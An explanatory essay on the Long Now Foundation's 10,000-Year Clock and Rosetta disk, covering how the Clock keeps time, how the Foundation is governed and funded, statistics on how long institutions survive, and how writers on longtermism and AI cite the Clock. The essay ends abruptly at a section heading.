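# The Long Now Foundation and its 10,000-Year Clock as a model for long-lasting institutions

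## What are the Long Now Foundation and its Clock, and how is the Clock built to last?

The Long Now Foundation is a non-profit cultural institution in San Francisco that promotes long-term thinking, a habit of considering centuries and millennia that isn't tied to any particular moral theory. Its most famous project, the Clock, is a mechanical clock hundreds of feet tall inside a mountain in West Texas. Its designers want it to keep time for 10,000 years. A smaller project, the Rosetta disk, is a piece of metal three inches across with microscopic pages about more than 1,500 languages.

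Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, also take an interest in the Foundation. They soon face the practical question of how to make something that still works, and still does what its makers wanted, long after those makers are dead. The Foundation is one of the few groups that have tried to answer that question by building something physical, and it has been working on it since 1996.

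### Origins and construction

Danny Hillis, the computer scientist who conceived the Clock, spent the 1980s building some of the world's fastest supercomputers. It bothered him that people kept treating the year 2000 as the limit of the future, so that the future seemed to have shrunk by a year for every year of his life. Times Higher Education dates his first proposal for a giant, slow clock to 1993. In *The Millennium Clock*, an essay for *Wired*, Hillis (1995) described a clock that would tick once a year, with a hand that moved once a century and a cuckoo that came out every thousand years.

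Hillis's engineer friends worried about the clock's power source, while Stewart Brand, creator of the do-it-yourself *Whole Earth Catalog*, started thinking about the organisation that would take care of it. Brand, Hillis and others set up the Foundation in 1996. Brand planned a clock to get people's attention, then a library to serve civilisation over the same 10,000 years. Alexander Rose, who joined in 1997 as the first employee and later ran the Foundation, recalls in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years* (2019) that the non-profit started out as "Clock Library".

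The Foundation's present name came from the musician Brian Eno. In a story reprinted in the Long Now Foundation's *The Long Now, now*, he recalls having dinner in an opulent loft in a run-down part of New York and realising that his hostess's "here" stopped at her front door and her friends' "now" meant only this week. He wrote in his notebook that he wanted to live in "a Big Here and a Long Now". According to the Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock*, another founding board member, Peter Schwartz, proposed the span of 10,000 years because humans have had a stable climate and technological progress for about that long. The Foundation writes years with five digits, so 2026 becomes 02026. Rose explains that the Clock has to show dates up to at least the year 12,000.

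Hillis and Rose finished the first prototype, about eight feet tall, on New Year's Eve 1999. At eight that evening they noticed that one dial would turn the wrong way at midnight, so they made a new shaft at a machine shop. The prototype struck twice for the second millennium, and it now stands in the Science Museum in London. In 2005 the team completed the next prototype, the Orrery, a mechanical display of the planets visible to the naked eye. That year Hillis and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, agreed to build a full-size clock on Bezos's land in Texas.

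Rose says the team had been thinking of a machine tens of feet tall. The caves on the property were unsuitable because of access problems, and once the builders decided to dig their own site, the design grew to fill a 500-foot vertical shaft. They completed the shaft in 2011 by pulling a giant reamer up from the bottom, and a purpose-built robot then sawed a spiral staircase into its walls over nearly two years. By spring 2018 the builders had finished excavating and had installed the first large components underground: the drive weight, the winder and the main gearing. At solar noon on the summer solstice of 2025, Hillis stood in the chamber and watched the Clock synchronise itself with the Sun for the first time. Bezos and his team took charge of it in 2026.

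The Foundation originally planned the Texas machine as a forerunner of the real clock, which would stand on a mountain it owns in Nevada, and some accounts still describe it that way. In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock*, Hillis explained in February 2024 that even a practice clock needed such good materials and such difficult digging that it became the real one. He now expects something else in Nevada. The $42 million price that still circulates, and that appeared in the headline of PBS's *This $42 Million-Dollar Timekeeping Device Runs for 10 Millennia*, is an early figure. Hillis said in 2024 that nobody yet knew the final cost, and that the underground space had cost more than the mechanism inside it.

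### How the Clock keeps time

No single source of time is good enough for 10,000 years. A pendulum keeps swinging but drifts from the true time. The noon Sun doesn't drift this way, but clouds can hide it for days and volcanic dust for years. Hillis combined the two by using a pendulum to count time and sunlight to correct the count whenever it gets through.

*Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011) describes in detail how the Clock keeps time. The pendulum completes a cycle every ten seconds. After thirty cycles, or five minutes, the mechanism advances by one tick, which makes 288 ticks a day and about 105,000 a year. The popular but mistaken claim that the Clock ticks once a year comes from Hillis's first proposals. It still appears in articles such as the MIT Alumni Association's *Alumnus Designs the Future of Time*, published when his team was already making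 parts for a rather different machine. Physics Today's *Time for the future* (2012) gives a tick every ten seconds, which is also fair if one counts the pendulum's beat.

Around noon, a beam of sunlight heats a sealed chamber of air, and the rising pressure drives a piston. If the piston moves before the Clock's count reaches noon, the Clock is slow and the mechanism adds a tick; if it moves after, the mechanism removes one. It makes at most one correction a day. The pendulum may gain or lost up to 0.8 seconds a day, about one five-minute tick over a year, so one sunny noon a year would keep the dials right to within five minutes. After a long dark spell, the Clock needs twelve sunny days to correct each hour of error. The mechanism cannot distinguish a clock that is half a day slow from one that is half a day fast, so if the error exceeds twelve hours, the Clock recovers the right time of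 day but may have gained or lost a day in its calendar. At one tick a year, the pendulum would need 144 years to drift that far.

Even a perfect sundial would run up to about a quarter of an hour ahead of or behind a perfect pendulum clock, depending on the season, because the Earth's orbit is elliptical and its axis is tilted. Astronomers call this difference the equation of time. The Clock's designers computed it for the whole 10,000 years and cut the result into a solid piece of metal called the Equation of Time cam. The cam turns once a year while a follower rides on its surface, and the height of the surface at each point sets that day's correction. The cam's shape changes gradually along its length to cover the later centuries.

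The cam also has to allow for the slowing of the Earth's rotation. Days are getting longer by about 1.8 milliseconds per century, so by the end of the Clock's span a day would be 0.18 seconds longer than today. The average day over that span would be 0.09 seconds longer, which adds up to about 3.8 days over 3.65 million days. The rotation could also change in ways that can't be predicted. An ice age would speed it up and melting ice caps would slow it down, and Hillis and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty at 37 days either way.

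Hillis seems to have changed the optics since that paper. In 2011 the plan was a prism that followed the Sun's noon height through the seasons, guided by a second cam that would search a wider band of sky as the uncertainty grew. In the 2016 Web of Stories interview *A bell at a tenth of the cost of a normal bell*, Hillis describes a large quartz lens that catches the Sun at the summer solstice, and he thinks one sunny solstice every 20 or 30 years will be enough. The two accounts don't quite fit together, because with the drift that the 2011 paper allows, 25 years without sun would put the Clock about two hours out, and it can correct only five minutes a day. Either the pendulum is more accurate than its specification, or Hillis had a looser standard in mind when he spoke.

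The temperature difference between day and night on the mountain top powers the Clock. Air near the surface expands and contracts, raising a heavy weight in the shaft, and the weight drives the pendulum as it sinks. It is unclear how long the Clock can run without human help. Hillis and colleagues designed it for up to 10,000 years between visits, but the Long Now Foundation now gives a figure of 500 years.

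The dials and bells need far more energy than the pendulum, and Hillis left visitors to supply most of it. The dials stay where the last visitor left them. If someone arrives fifty years later and turns a wheel, the calendar, Sun, Moon and stars advance to the present, where the mechanism stops the winding. The bells have a separate winder, a capstan that takes two or three people to turn and lifts a 10,000-pound weight. When fully wound, the bells ring at noon. Hillis notes that if nobody comes for a very long time, surplus energy can build up enough to ring the bells without visitors.

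### Counting months and ringing bells

The Clock has to convert its pendulum's ticks into days, months and years for the dials, and small errors in this conversion add up. Suppose a clockmaker built a Moon dial using the rough figure of 29.5 days per lunar month instead of the closer value of 29.5305882. Ten thousand years contain 3,652,425 days, which is 123,811 lunar months by the rough figure and 123,683 by the closer one, so the dial would show 128 too many full moons.

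Gears convert one rate into another through the ratio of their teeth, but a ratio correct to eight or nine digits is awkward to build from whole teeth. Friction also wears gears down. For the prototypes, Hillis instead used binary adders, a kind of mechanical computer in which each digit is a lever or pin with two positions, for 0 and 1. At regular intervals the device adds a fixed number to a running total, and each time the total overflows, the display advances one step. The fixed number sets the ratio. With 32 digits, the ratio can be set extremely precisely, and a future keeper who finds that the Earth has slowed more than expected can change it by moving pins, without cutting new gears.

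The Clock in Texas uses gears for its astronomical displays, and Hillis and colleagues list a ratio for each. Popular accounts often say that adders have replaced gears in the Clock, but this describes the prototypes better. The gears for the lunar month give 29.53057085 days. The predicted average over the next 10,000 years is 29.53057019 days, slightly below today's value because days are lengthening. After 10,000 years, the error would be about two hours.

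Eno contributed the chimes. Church bell-ringers have long practised change ringing, in which they work through the possible orders of a set of bells without repeating one. Eno noticed that ten bells have almost as many orders as there are days in 10,000 years. Any of the ten can come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. Hillis confirms in the 2016 interview that each day's melody is one such order, with every bell sounding once. At one a day, the orders last about 9,935 years. The Foundation's statement that the chimes will not repeat for over 10,000 years is therefore true only if the bells miss about 65 years' worth of days, which is likely because people must hike for a day to wind the Clock.

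Hillis devised the algorithm, and a stack of Geneva wheels carries it out. These slotted, star-shaped wheels convert continuous rotation into separate jumps, one for each stroke of a bell.

### Five design principles

The Long Now Foundation recommends that anyone designing for the long term follow five principles, which emerged from Hillis's work: longevity, maintainability, transparency, evolvability and scalability.

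Longevity means that the Clock should show the correct time for 10,000 years. The design rules for this include moving slowly, avoiding friction, staying clean and dry, and expecting earthquakes. The site helps because the mountain is in high desert and the temperature in the shaft stays at about 55 degrees Fahrenheit all year, so nothing freezes and thaws. Most of the metal is marine-grade stainless steel. The bearings are ceramic because ceramic needs no oil, and because metals that touch for centuries can corrode each other or fuse. Hillis reports that his team built test equipment to run the unusual mechanisms through 10,000 years' worth of cycles. These tests are good evidence about wear, but weaker evidence about slow chemical changes, which can't be sped up in the same way.

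Another rule is not to tempt thieves. In his 1995 essay, Hillis wrote that he worried less about corrosion and power than about people, who scrap whatever they think is unimportant and eventually destroy whatever becomes a symbol. He thought things survive by being large and worthless, like Stonehenge, or by getting lost. The Clock is large, and the hard climb to it through rattlesnake country gives it some of the protection of being lost, but its titanium and sapphire may be valuable enough to steal.

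The Clock's maintainability principle is that people with Bronze Age technology should be able to keep it going. This seems plausible for cleaning, winding and simple repairs, partly because the Clock uses no lubrication, but less plausible for the optics. Hillis says the quartz prisms and lenses stretched the state of the art in precision manufacturing. A Bronze Age keeper who cracked one could not make another, so the Clock depends on its least replaceable parts escaping serious damage.

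Transparency means that a stranger should be able to work out the mechanism by looking closely at it. This rules out an atomic clock, which is far more accurate than any pendulum but which nobody could understand by inspection or mend with hand tools. Evolvability means that later generations should be able to improve the Clock, so the designers kept its functions separate, with simple connections between them. For example, visitors can adjust the Moon display to match the real Moon, and the Clock records their adjustments, so over the centuries it will also measure the slowing of the Earth's rotation. Hillis doubts that the Clock will ever be complete, and he compares it to the Sphinx, which people kept adding to for thousands of years.

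Finally, scalability means that the same design should work at any size from a tabletop up. This let the team learn from small machines before excavating a mountain, though not about every part of the Clock. The Long Now Foundation's *Clock Chime Mechanism* notes that none of the early prototypes had working chimes, and the builders had to develop those separately.

### The Rosetta disk

The library half of Brand's plan has so far produced much smaller objects. In 1998 the Foundation held a conference on how to keep digital files usable over centuries. Digital storage media decay, and even an intact disk is useless without the right drive, software and file format, so somebody has to keep copying the files to newer systems. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Very Long Term Backup*, Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive suggested a technique from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory,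 for etching tiny pictures of pages into silicon. The maker then deposits nickel on top to form the finished disk, a metal cast with an estimated lifespan of 2,000 to 10,000 years.

Each page is a picture, so a reader needs only a microscope. The Foundation accepted a lower capacity to make the pages readable this way. The Rosetta Project's *Technology* puts the technique's limit at 200,000 pages per disk, but reading the densest etching requires an electron microscope. The limit is about 30,000 if the pages are large enough to read with an optical microscope.

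The disk the Foundation completed in 2008 holds over 13,000 pages, each half a millimetre across, on more than 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. According to the Rosetta Project's *Concept*, the pages for each language include descriptions of its speakers, maps, notes on its writing and grammar, a basic vocabulary and, where possible, texts. On the other side, a message in eight major languages spirals inward, shrinking from ordinary print to lettering too small to see, to suggest that the reader use a magnifier.

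Many of the texts are translations of the same passage, the opening chapters of Genesis. The name refers to the Rosetta Stone, which also repeats one text, a decree, in hieroglyphs, Demotic (an everyday Egyptian script) and Greek. Scholars could read the Greek, so they knew what the hieroglyphs had to mean. They started with names, which sound much alike in any language, and then matched recurring signs with recurring words. A reader who knows any one of the disk's 1,500 languages can start to work out the others in the same way, with word lists and grammars to help. The Foundation chose Genesis because it assumed that someone had already collected the translations. Nobody had, and a job that it expected to take one year took eight.

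Its archivists follow the rule that lots of copies keep stuff safe, although the first edition ran to only five or six disks, at $25,000 each. Some copies have gone into space. ESA's *Rosetta disk goes back to the future* (2002) reports that the European Space Agency attached an earlier nickel disk, with about 1,000 languages, to its Rosetta comet probe. The mission's scientists expected the probe to circle the Sun for thousands of years, but controllers steered it into comet 67P on 30 September 2016, according to ESA's *Mission complete* (2016). The Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library* says the disk landed on the comet in 2014 with the small lander Philae. In fact it was on the orbiter, which came down two years later, and nobody knows what condition the disk is in.

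Three more spacecraft carried Rosetta data to or towards the Moon, not on Rosetta disks but in larger archives assembled by another non-profit, the Arch Mission Foundation. The first archive held about 20,000 etched pages and another 200 gigabytes of digital data, and the Rosetta pages were included partly to help a finder decipher the rest. The Israeli lander Beresheet crashed with it in 2019 at more than 3,000 kilometres an hour, but Arch Mission's co-founder, Nova Spivack, thinks the archive probably survived. The American lander Peregrine, carrying the second, burned up over the Pacific in January 2024. A month later, Odysseus landed the third archive intact about 300 kilometres from the lunar south pole.

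## Who looks after the Clock, and what makes an institution last?

In 2019, after 22 years at the Foundation, Rose said that engineering a machine to last 10,000 years was in a way the easy project, and that making an institution last as long was the difficult one. People have made objects that have survived for 10,000 years, but no organisation has come close. The Catholic Church, one of the oldest Rose could name, goes back almost 2,000 years.

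### The Clock's keepers

The Foundation does not look after the Clock. Hillis wrote in February 2024 that it has never used its own funds to build the clocks and has not taken on owning or maintaining them, except for what it displays at the Interval, its bar and meeting place in San Francisco. He said that caretaking needs a different kind of organisation with different skills, and that the Texas Clock will need more money than the Foundation can afford. A different wealthy individual paid for each machine: Jacqui Safra for the first prototype, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold for the Orrery, and Bezos for the Clock. Rose compares this to the Medici's patronage, and thinks the project was too strange for groups of donors to fund.

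Hillis announced the 2026 handover to Bezos in a summer update on the Long Now Foundation's website. Bezos's team will complete the Clock with his own anniversary displays, finish commissioning it and prepare it for visitors. Bezos has assured Hillis that the Foundation's members will get priority when the site opens, though Hillis gives no date. Hillis has begun working with the Foundation to find a less remote site for the next clock of this size.

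The Foundation's pages name no trust, endowment or successor to care for the Clock after Bezos. He may have made private arrangements. If he hasn't, the Clock's future depends on how long he stays interested in it, and then on whoever inherits or buys the land.

Hillis says the Clock has no scheduled maintenance, although some parts may eventually break or need cleaning, and he expects the caretaker's main chore to be protecting it from vandals. The Clock could probably survive several decades of neglect if nobody damaged it, but a neglected site is easy to rob. The keeper therefore needs skill with clocks less than legal control of the mountain and the means to guard it, both of which depend on courts, property law and money continuing to work.

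Routine care of the London prototype has already lapsed. Kevin Kelly, who sits on the Foundation's board, admits in *Clock in the Mountain* that there have been "moments when it was not wound", which he finds somewhat worrisome. He doesn't say how often this happened or for how long, and stopping doesn't harm a clock. But the lapse came early in the machine's life, in a national museum whose staff look after old machines for a living.

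### What old organisations have in common

As it neared the end of its first 25 years, the Long Now Foundation adopted that span, about one human generation, as a planning unit and called it the Long Now Quarter. There are 400 of these quarters in 10,000 years. The Foundation had worked on the Clock and built a community during the first quarter, and it wanted to use the second to work out how to make an organisation last. In February 2019 it invited board members, staff and outside experts to a workshop on this question at the Interval.

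One of the speakers, Samo Burja, who studies how civilisations function, argued that institutions depend on a great deal of knowledge that outsiders can't see. He calls it "intellectual dark matter", because we can infer that it exists only from the fact that institutions would fall apart without it. If Burja is right, an organisation can keep every document it produced and still lose what it needs to function. Laura Welcher, the linguist who directed the Rosetta Project, similarly distinguished between preserving information and preserving its meaning. Katherine Fulton, a board member who has worked with foundations as they pass from one generation to the next, said that a successful handover depends a lot on the governing systems the founders set up at the start.

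The Long Now Foundation had been tracking old organisations informally for years when Rose began a formal study in 2019, noting that there was surprisingly little data-driven research on why they succeed. *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, his talk at the workshop, gives some early figures. In a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old, 3,100 were in Japan. About 90% of companies that old have 300 employees or fewer. Of 1,000 companies more than 300 years old, 23% are in the alcohol industry, not counting pubs, restaurants and hotels that also sell it. Rose gave a rougher figure for older companies in his other 2019 talk, saying that probably a third of those over 500 or 1,000 years old are in wine, beer or sake.

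Rose also looked for the mechanisms that keep institutions going. At the Ise Shrine in Japan, builders put up a new shrine beside the old one every 20 years, move the treasures across and take the old one apart, so the wood and thatch never have to last long. Each generation of craftsmen also has to teach the next on a real building with a deadline, which passes on the knowledge that Burja worries about. Universities have to attract a new class of students every year, which forces them to adjust when their teaching stops being relevant, and more than 40 of them are over 500 years old. Rose says every system he has found that lasted this long works in cycles. *How Institutions Learn*, a 2026 announcement from the Long Now Foundation, compares long-lived institutions to a forest rather than a machine. But the Clock's designers relied on durable parts instead of regular renewal.

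Other organisations may learn little from some of the most impressive long-lived institutions. Rose told the workshop that the lessons of the Catholic Church and a Japanese temple-building company are among the hardest to transfer, because their success came from highly specific circumstances that no other organisation will share.

Rose's figures have a more basic problem because they describe only survivors. Suppose 10,000 brewers and 1,000 bookbinders were in business in 1600, and one in a thousand of each is still operating. A list of old companies would then contain ten brewers and one bookbinder, and brewing would seem to help a company last even though both trades had the same odds of survival. To find out whether alcohol helps, Rose would have to count the breweries that closed.

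The figure for company size has the same weakness. In a modern economy, far more than 90% of all companies have 300 employees or fewer. If only 90% of very old companies are that small, they tend to be larger than average, which is the opposite of what the figure seems to show.

Rose also claims that company lifespans are shrinking by almost a year every year. He says the average Fortune 500 company was 61 years old in 1950 and only 18 when he spoke. Those figures work out to a drop of about 0.6 years per year. The average age of companies on a list also drops when young companies grow fast enough to join it, even if no old company closes.

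### The odds of lasting 10,000 years

A 2015 study by researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems in New Mexico, included companies that had failed. The researchers estimated that a typical company lasts about ten years before it is taken over, merged or liquidated. A company's chance of dying didn't depend on its age or what it sold. This counts against the idea that brewing protects a company, although an advantage that only matters over centuries might not show up among modern firms. The researchers also counted mergers as deaths, so a brewery that kept brewing under a new owner would count as dead.

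An organisation's annual failure rate is the chance that it ceases to exist in a given year. If the rate is *r* and never changes, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*) to the power of *n*. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The table shows the results for several constant rates.

| Annual failure rate | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
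|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (half fail within ten years) | 0.1% | 8 in 10^31 | 1 in 10^301 |
| 4.5% (99% fail within a century) | 1% | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^200 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 2 in 10^44 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

The first row treats the Santa Fe figure of ten years as the time in which half of companies die. The second assumes that 99% of organisations die each century, an estimate sometimes used in arguments about whether to leave money in trust for thousands of years. That death rate is slightly lower than the Santa Fe figure implies, so it seems reasonable for ordinary businesses. It's probably too high for organisations meant to be permanent, such as universities.

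To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, an institution needs an annual risk of failure of about 0.007%, or one in 14,400. It would be very hard to check whether an institution had achieved this, because even someone who watched a thousand such institutions would see one fail only about every 14 years.

But assuming a constant failure rate can be badly misleading. Institutions differ, and the fragile ones tend to fail first, so the failure rate among the survivors falls over time even if no single institution becomes any safer. Suppose that 99 in every 100 institutions have an annual failure rate of 1% and the other has a rate of 0.007%. The average rate at the start is 0.99%, yet the chance that an institution picked at random lasts 10,000 years is about 1 in 200, compared with 2 in 10^44 if they all had a rate of 1%. After the first 1,000 years, more than 99% of the survivors would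 be the durable kind. The odds over 10,000 years therefore depend almost entirely on whether a few extremely durable institutions exist, which can't be determined from an average failure rate.

The failure rate can also change as an organisation ages. Sociologists have often found that young organisations fail more often than established ones, a pattern known as the "liability of newness", but the Santa Fe researchers found no effect of age. If newness is a liability, an organisation that survives its early decades has better prospects than a constant failure rate implies.

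Institutions also fail in clusters, so a count of past failures can make the odds of survival look worse than they are. Many thousands of waqfs, charitable endowments that Islamic law treats as perpetual, have disappeared, but a single conquest can close every endowment in a region. If such conquests arrived at random, once every 200 years on average, and nothing else ever closed an endowment, each one would have a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A historian of any one region would still most likely find thousands of closed endowments and no survivors, even though the odds for each, while poor, were much better than one in many thousands. Clustering also makes the future harder to predict from the past, since before 1945 no war could have destroyed most of the world's institutions at once.

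All these rates count only organisations that cease to exist. An organisation can also survive but gradually stop pursuing its founders' aims, which writers on the subject call value drift. If drift counts as failure, the rates are higher. But founders' aims may deserve to change. Rose told the workshop that wanting to be a long-term institution "is not inherently good". The Foundation had always promoted long-term thinking without attaching many values to it, and he no longer thought this was intellectually honest, because people have to ask what they are trying to perpetuate.

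### The Foundation at thirty

The Foundation turned 30 in 2026, but its survival so far is only weak evidence that it will last. Even at the failure rate of ordinary companies, one organisation in eight survives 30 years. Thirty years is also too short to distinguish an organisation with a 1% annual risk of failure, which will probably fail within a century, from one with a 0.007% risk, which has an even chance of lasting 10,000 years. The first has a 74% chance of reaching 30, and the second has a 99.8% chance.

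The Foundation's handling of its first change of generation is more informative. Rose warned in 2019 that the most dangerous time for an organisation comes one generation after its founding, when it is no longer new and exciting but isn't yet old enough for people to value it for its age. He also expected the finished Clock to make things harder, because people can criticise a real object in ways they can't criticise an idea. He gave no figures to support the warning about the second generation, so it is best read as an experienced manager's judgement.

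Rose stepped down as executive director in 2023 after more than 26 years. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Honoring Alexander Rose*, he planned to keep working on the Clock and to write a book about long-lived institutions. Rebecca Lendl, who had worked for several arts and technology non-profits, took over as interim director. In early 2025 the foundation announced her as executive director and Patrick Dowd as president of the board. The Wikipedia article *Long Now Foundation* lists Mick Costigan as chair in February 2026 and Dowd as an emeritus member. Later that year the foundation announced that Lendl would leave in September and it was looking for a successor.

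In that announcement the Foundation says it is emerging from its first generational transition stronger and sharper. The announcement is a farewell tribute, so it isn't independent evidence, but some of the changes are concrete. Lendl reorganised the staff, and the Foundation set up permanent archives at Stanford University and the Nevada Museum of Art, which could keep its records safe if it closed. The rapid turnover of leaders might mean that the Foundation no longer depends on one person, or that it has trouble keeping them. Brand and Eno were still on the board in February 2026, so it is not yet known how the Foundation would manage without any of its founders.

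The Foundation's finances are sound for a small non-profit, but they don't yet provide much security. According to ProPublica's *Long Now Foundation*, a collection of its tax filings, it took in $4.76 million in 2023 and spent $4.85 million. Its net assets were $11.46 million, about double the 2010 figure. That would cover about 2.4 years of spending, or less if some of it is held as property, such as the Foundation's land in Nevada. The Foundation ran a deficit in seven of the 14 years from 2010 to 2023, including every year from 2015 to 2018, when the deficits totaled $2.3 million. Grantable's *The Long Now Foundation*, a summary of the 2024 filing, puts both income and spending that year at $4.2 million.

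Donations made up 58% of the Foundation's income in 2023, but they vary a lot. That year they fell to less than half of the previous year's total of almost $6 million. The Foundation's bar, The Interval, provides steadier income. Rose persuaded a sceptical board to open it after noticing how many old companies sold alcohol. This was weak evidence that selling alcohol helps an organisation to last, but the bar has been a useful source of money. According to ProPublica, the Foundation's profit on goods sold, before wages, rose from nothing in 2013 to $527,000 in 2015 and $660,000 in 2023. Most of this probably comes from drinks.

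At the 2019 workshop, Rose went back to a business plan that the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden had written for the Foundation in 1997, which included several things the Foundation didn't yet have. By 2019 the Foundation had sources of funding, a membership and a community of donors, but it still had no endowment, and nobody had offered to leave it their estate. To cover the Foundation's 2023 spending, an endowment paying out 4% a year would have to hold about $121 million, more than ten times the Foundation's net assets.

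## What do writers on the long-term future and on AI take from the Clock?

Most of the many writers on the Clock treat it as a symbol that widens people's sense of time. Some writers on preserving records treat the Foundation's work as an example of engineering for durability. Far fewer writers use the Clock as a precedent for designing institutions, and writers on AI governance hardly seem to do it at all.

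### Who cites the Clock, and for what

The public philosopher Roman Krznaric celebrates the Clock in *The Good Ancestor* (2020), which sorts long-term thinking into six kinds. According to a review in RIBA Journal, he discusses the Clock under "deep time humility", the sense of how short human history is, along with bristlecone pines that are almost 5,000 years old. He puts projects that kept people organised for centuries under another heading, "cathedral thinking", including the Ise Shrine, Ulm Minster, which took more than 500 years to complete, and the Dutch system of managing water in polders, which dates from 1533. Krznaric therefore uses the Clock to change how readers feel about time, and other examples to show how people sustain a project. He has a connection to the Foundation, having given a talk there, *Becoming a Better Ancestor*, in the year the book came out.

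The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti, who spent 32 months among the planners of Finland's nuclear waste repository, also cites the Clock in his book *Deep Time Reckoning* (2020). He later went camping in Nevada with the Foundation's staff, donors and members. He reports in *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond* that they described the Clock as a "piece of theater" meant to provoke debate, or as a mirror in which each generation would see its own views.

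Critics also treat the Clock as a symbol, and they often describe Hillis's 1995 proposal rather than the machine in Texas. The philosopher Graeme Forbes, writing in The Conversation in 2018, describes a clock with a year hand, a century hand and a cuckoo. The political scientist David Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* (2022), says it ticks once a year. Bastian (2024), in *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, says it beats in years, centuries and millennia. Hillis might not mind, because he thinks people can get much of the benefit just from hearing the Clock's story, and he says many are surprised to learn that it exists. But if most of the benefit comes from the story, it matters less whether the Clock really runs for 10,000 years. Hillis answers that a real machine gives the story more weight.

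One example of the engineering interest is *Time, bits, and nickel* (2024), a paper about protecting cultural records, many of which now exist only in digital form. It defines the "long now" as a span of 20,000 years, half in the past and half in the future, and compares this with the *longue durée*, the historian Fernand Braudel's term for the slow-changing conditions underneath political events. The Rosetta disk is probably more useful to archivists than the Clock, since they need to store records.

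Longtermists treat the Foundation as a forerunner. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* notes that the philosopher William MacAskill acknowledges the Foundation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The post argues that long-term thinking is much older than the word "longtermism", which dates from 2017. This gives the Foundation a place in the history of long-term thinking, but it isn't a reason to copy how the Foundation works.

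Writers on AI use examples other than the Clock when they want an institution with a long horizon. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), which discusses how to build institutions for AI governance, points to commissioners for future generations, officials who speak for people not yet born. Wales passed a law in 2015 to appoint one. The AI project closest in ambition to the Foundation's is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the study will assemble a new panel about every five years, for at least a century, to reassess the state of AI and its effects on society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed it after people responded well to a panel on AI's long-term future that he had commissioned in 2008. The study resembles the Ise Shrine more than the Clock, because it relies on people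 repeating the work at regular intervals.

Few people treat the Clock as an institutional precedent, because institution designers want a track record and the Clock first synchronised itself with the Sun in 2025. Even Rose studied breweries, universities and shrines when he wanted to know how organisations last.

### Pace layers

Officials have shown more interest in the Foundation's diagram of "pace layers", an idea Brand developed in conversation with Eno. He divides a civilisation into six layers, from the fastest-changing to the slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Clothes change with the season and products within a few years, while a country may take decades to replace its railways and longer to change its system of government. Languages and religions change over centuries, and nature usually changes more slowly still.

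Brand claims that a healthy society needs all these speeds. People in the fast layers try things out, while the slow layers preserve what works and absorb the shock when an experiment fails. Trouble starts when one layer forces its pace on another, as when loggers take a few years to fell a forest that took centuries to grow. A slow layer can also hold back a faster one, as when Soviet planners tried to run commerce at the speed of government and left little room for experiment.

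Rose's first project for the Foundation was drawing a presentable version of the diagram, and by 2019 he had seen British parliamentarians and US government workers use it. He doesn't name them or mention a decision it affected. Still, his account is the clearest sign that one of the Foundation's ideas has reached people who run institutions, and they can use it without the Clock.

The diagram is less helpful for predicting how long a particular institution will last. Some of the breweries in Rose's research are centuries older than the governments that tax them, although commerce is supposed to be the faster layer. This is consistent with Brand's claim about how quickly a whole layer changes, because a layer can change quickly while a few of its members stay much the same for 500 years.

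### Long-term thinking and longtermism

In Roland Berger's *The futurists changing the way we look at time*, the forecaster Paul Saffo, a Long Now board member, says the Foundation considers anything shorter than 10,000 years short-termism. But he advises everyone else just to double their usual horizon, and says 20 years might be long-term for a company. People can follow this advice whatever they think they owe future generations.

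Longtermists usually argue that future people matter as much as people alive today and that there could be vastly more of them, so preventing human extinction is extraordinarily important. This leads them to rank risks. In *Longtermism*, Muñoz-Sueiro reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century: 1 in 10 from AGI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. A donor could use these estimates to decide what to fund, but visiting the Clock wouldn't be enough to make that decision.

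Karpf says the Foundation "isn't quite the same as longtermism, but it isn't all that different either". He associates the Foundation with the West Coast technology scene of the late 1990s and longtermism with moral philosophy at Oxford and Cambridge. In his view, both groups believe that technological change is accelerating and mostly good, and that we live at a turning point in history. He says longtermists add a utilitarian calculation to these beliefs.

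Karpf is right about the optimism. Hillis, for instance, believes that people are getting better over the long run. The claim about a turning point is less convincing. The Foundation chose a future of 10,000 years to match the past 10,000. According to a passage from its website that Muñoz-Sueiro quotes, this "assumes we are in the middle of whatever journey we are on". Being halfway through a journey doesn't make this century any more decisive than the others. Many longtermists think this century could be decisive, and that belief explains much of their urgency about AI.

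People close to the Foundation sometimes blur longtermism with long-term thinking in general. Muñoz-Sueiro wants scholars to distinguish them, but she first heard of longtermism from a member of the Foundation speaking to a gathering of basket weavers in Spain. His examples included the Clock, a project to bring back the woolly mammoth, and a party planned for 2269, for which he already had a ticket to hand down. She treats the talk as an introduction to longtermism, although none of these examples does much to prevent human extinction.

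In *Clock*, a speculative piece narrated from the 2030s, Hong ties the Clock more closely to longtermism. Hong cites a passage in Brand's book about the "greatest good for the greatest number" and says both rest on the same reasoning, that future people will outnumber us and so their needs should come first. If this is a fair reading of Brand, one of longtermism's main premises was already circulating at the Foundation in the 1990s.

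Hong also makes the most direct connection between the Clock and AI. The narrator hears that members of the technology elite have announced a new Doomsday Clock to count down to an AI apocalypse, while funding the biggest AI projects themselves. Hong argues that people who make grand predictions, whether hopeful or frightening, gain authority today from a future that nobody can inspect. This seems fair for claims about the next 10,000 years, but it is less fair to forecasts about AI, many of which can be proved wrong within a few years.

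### The case against the Clock

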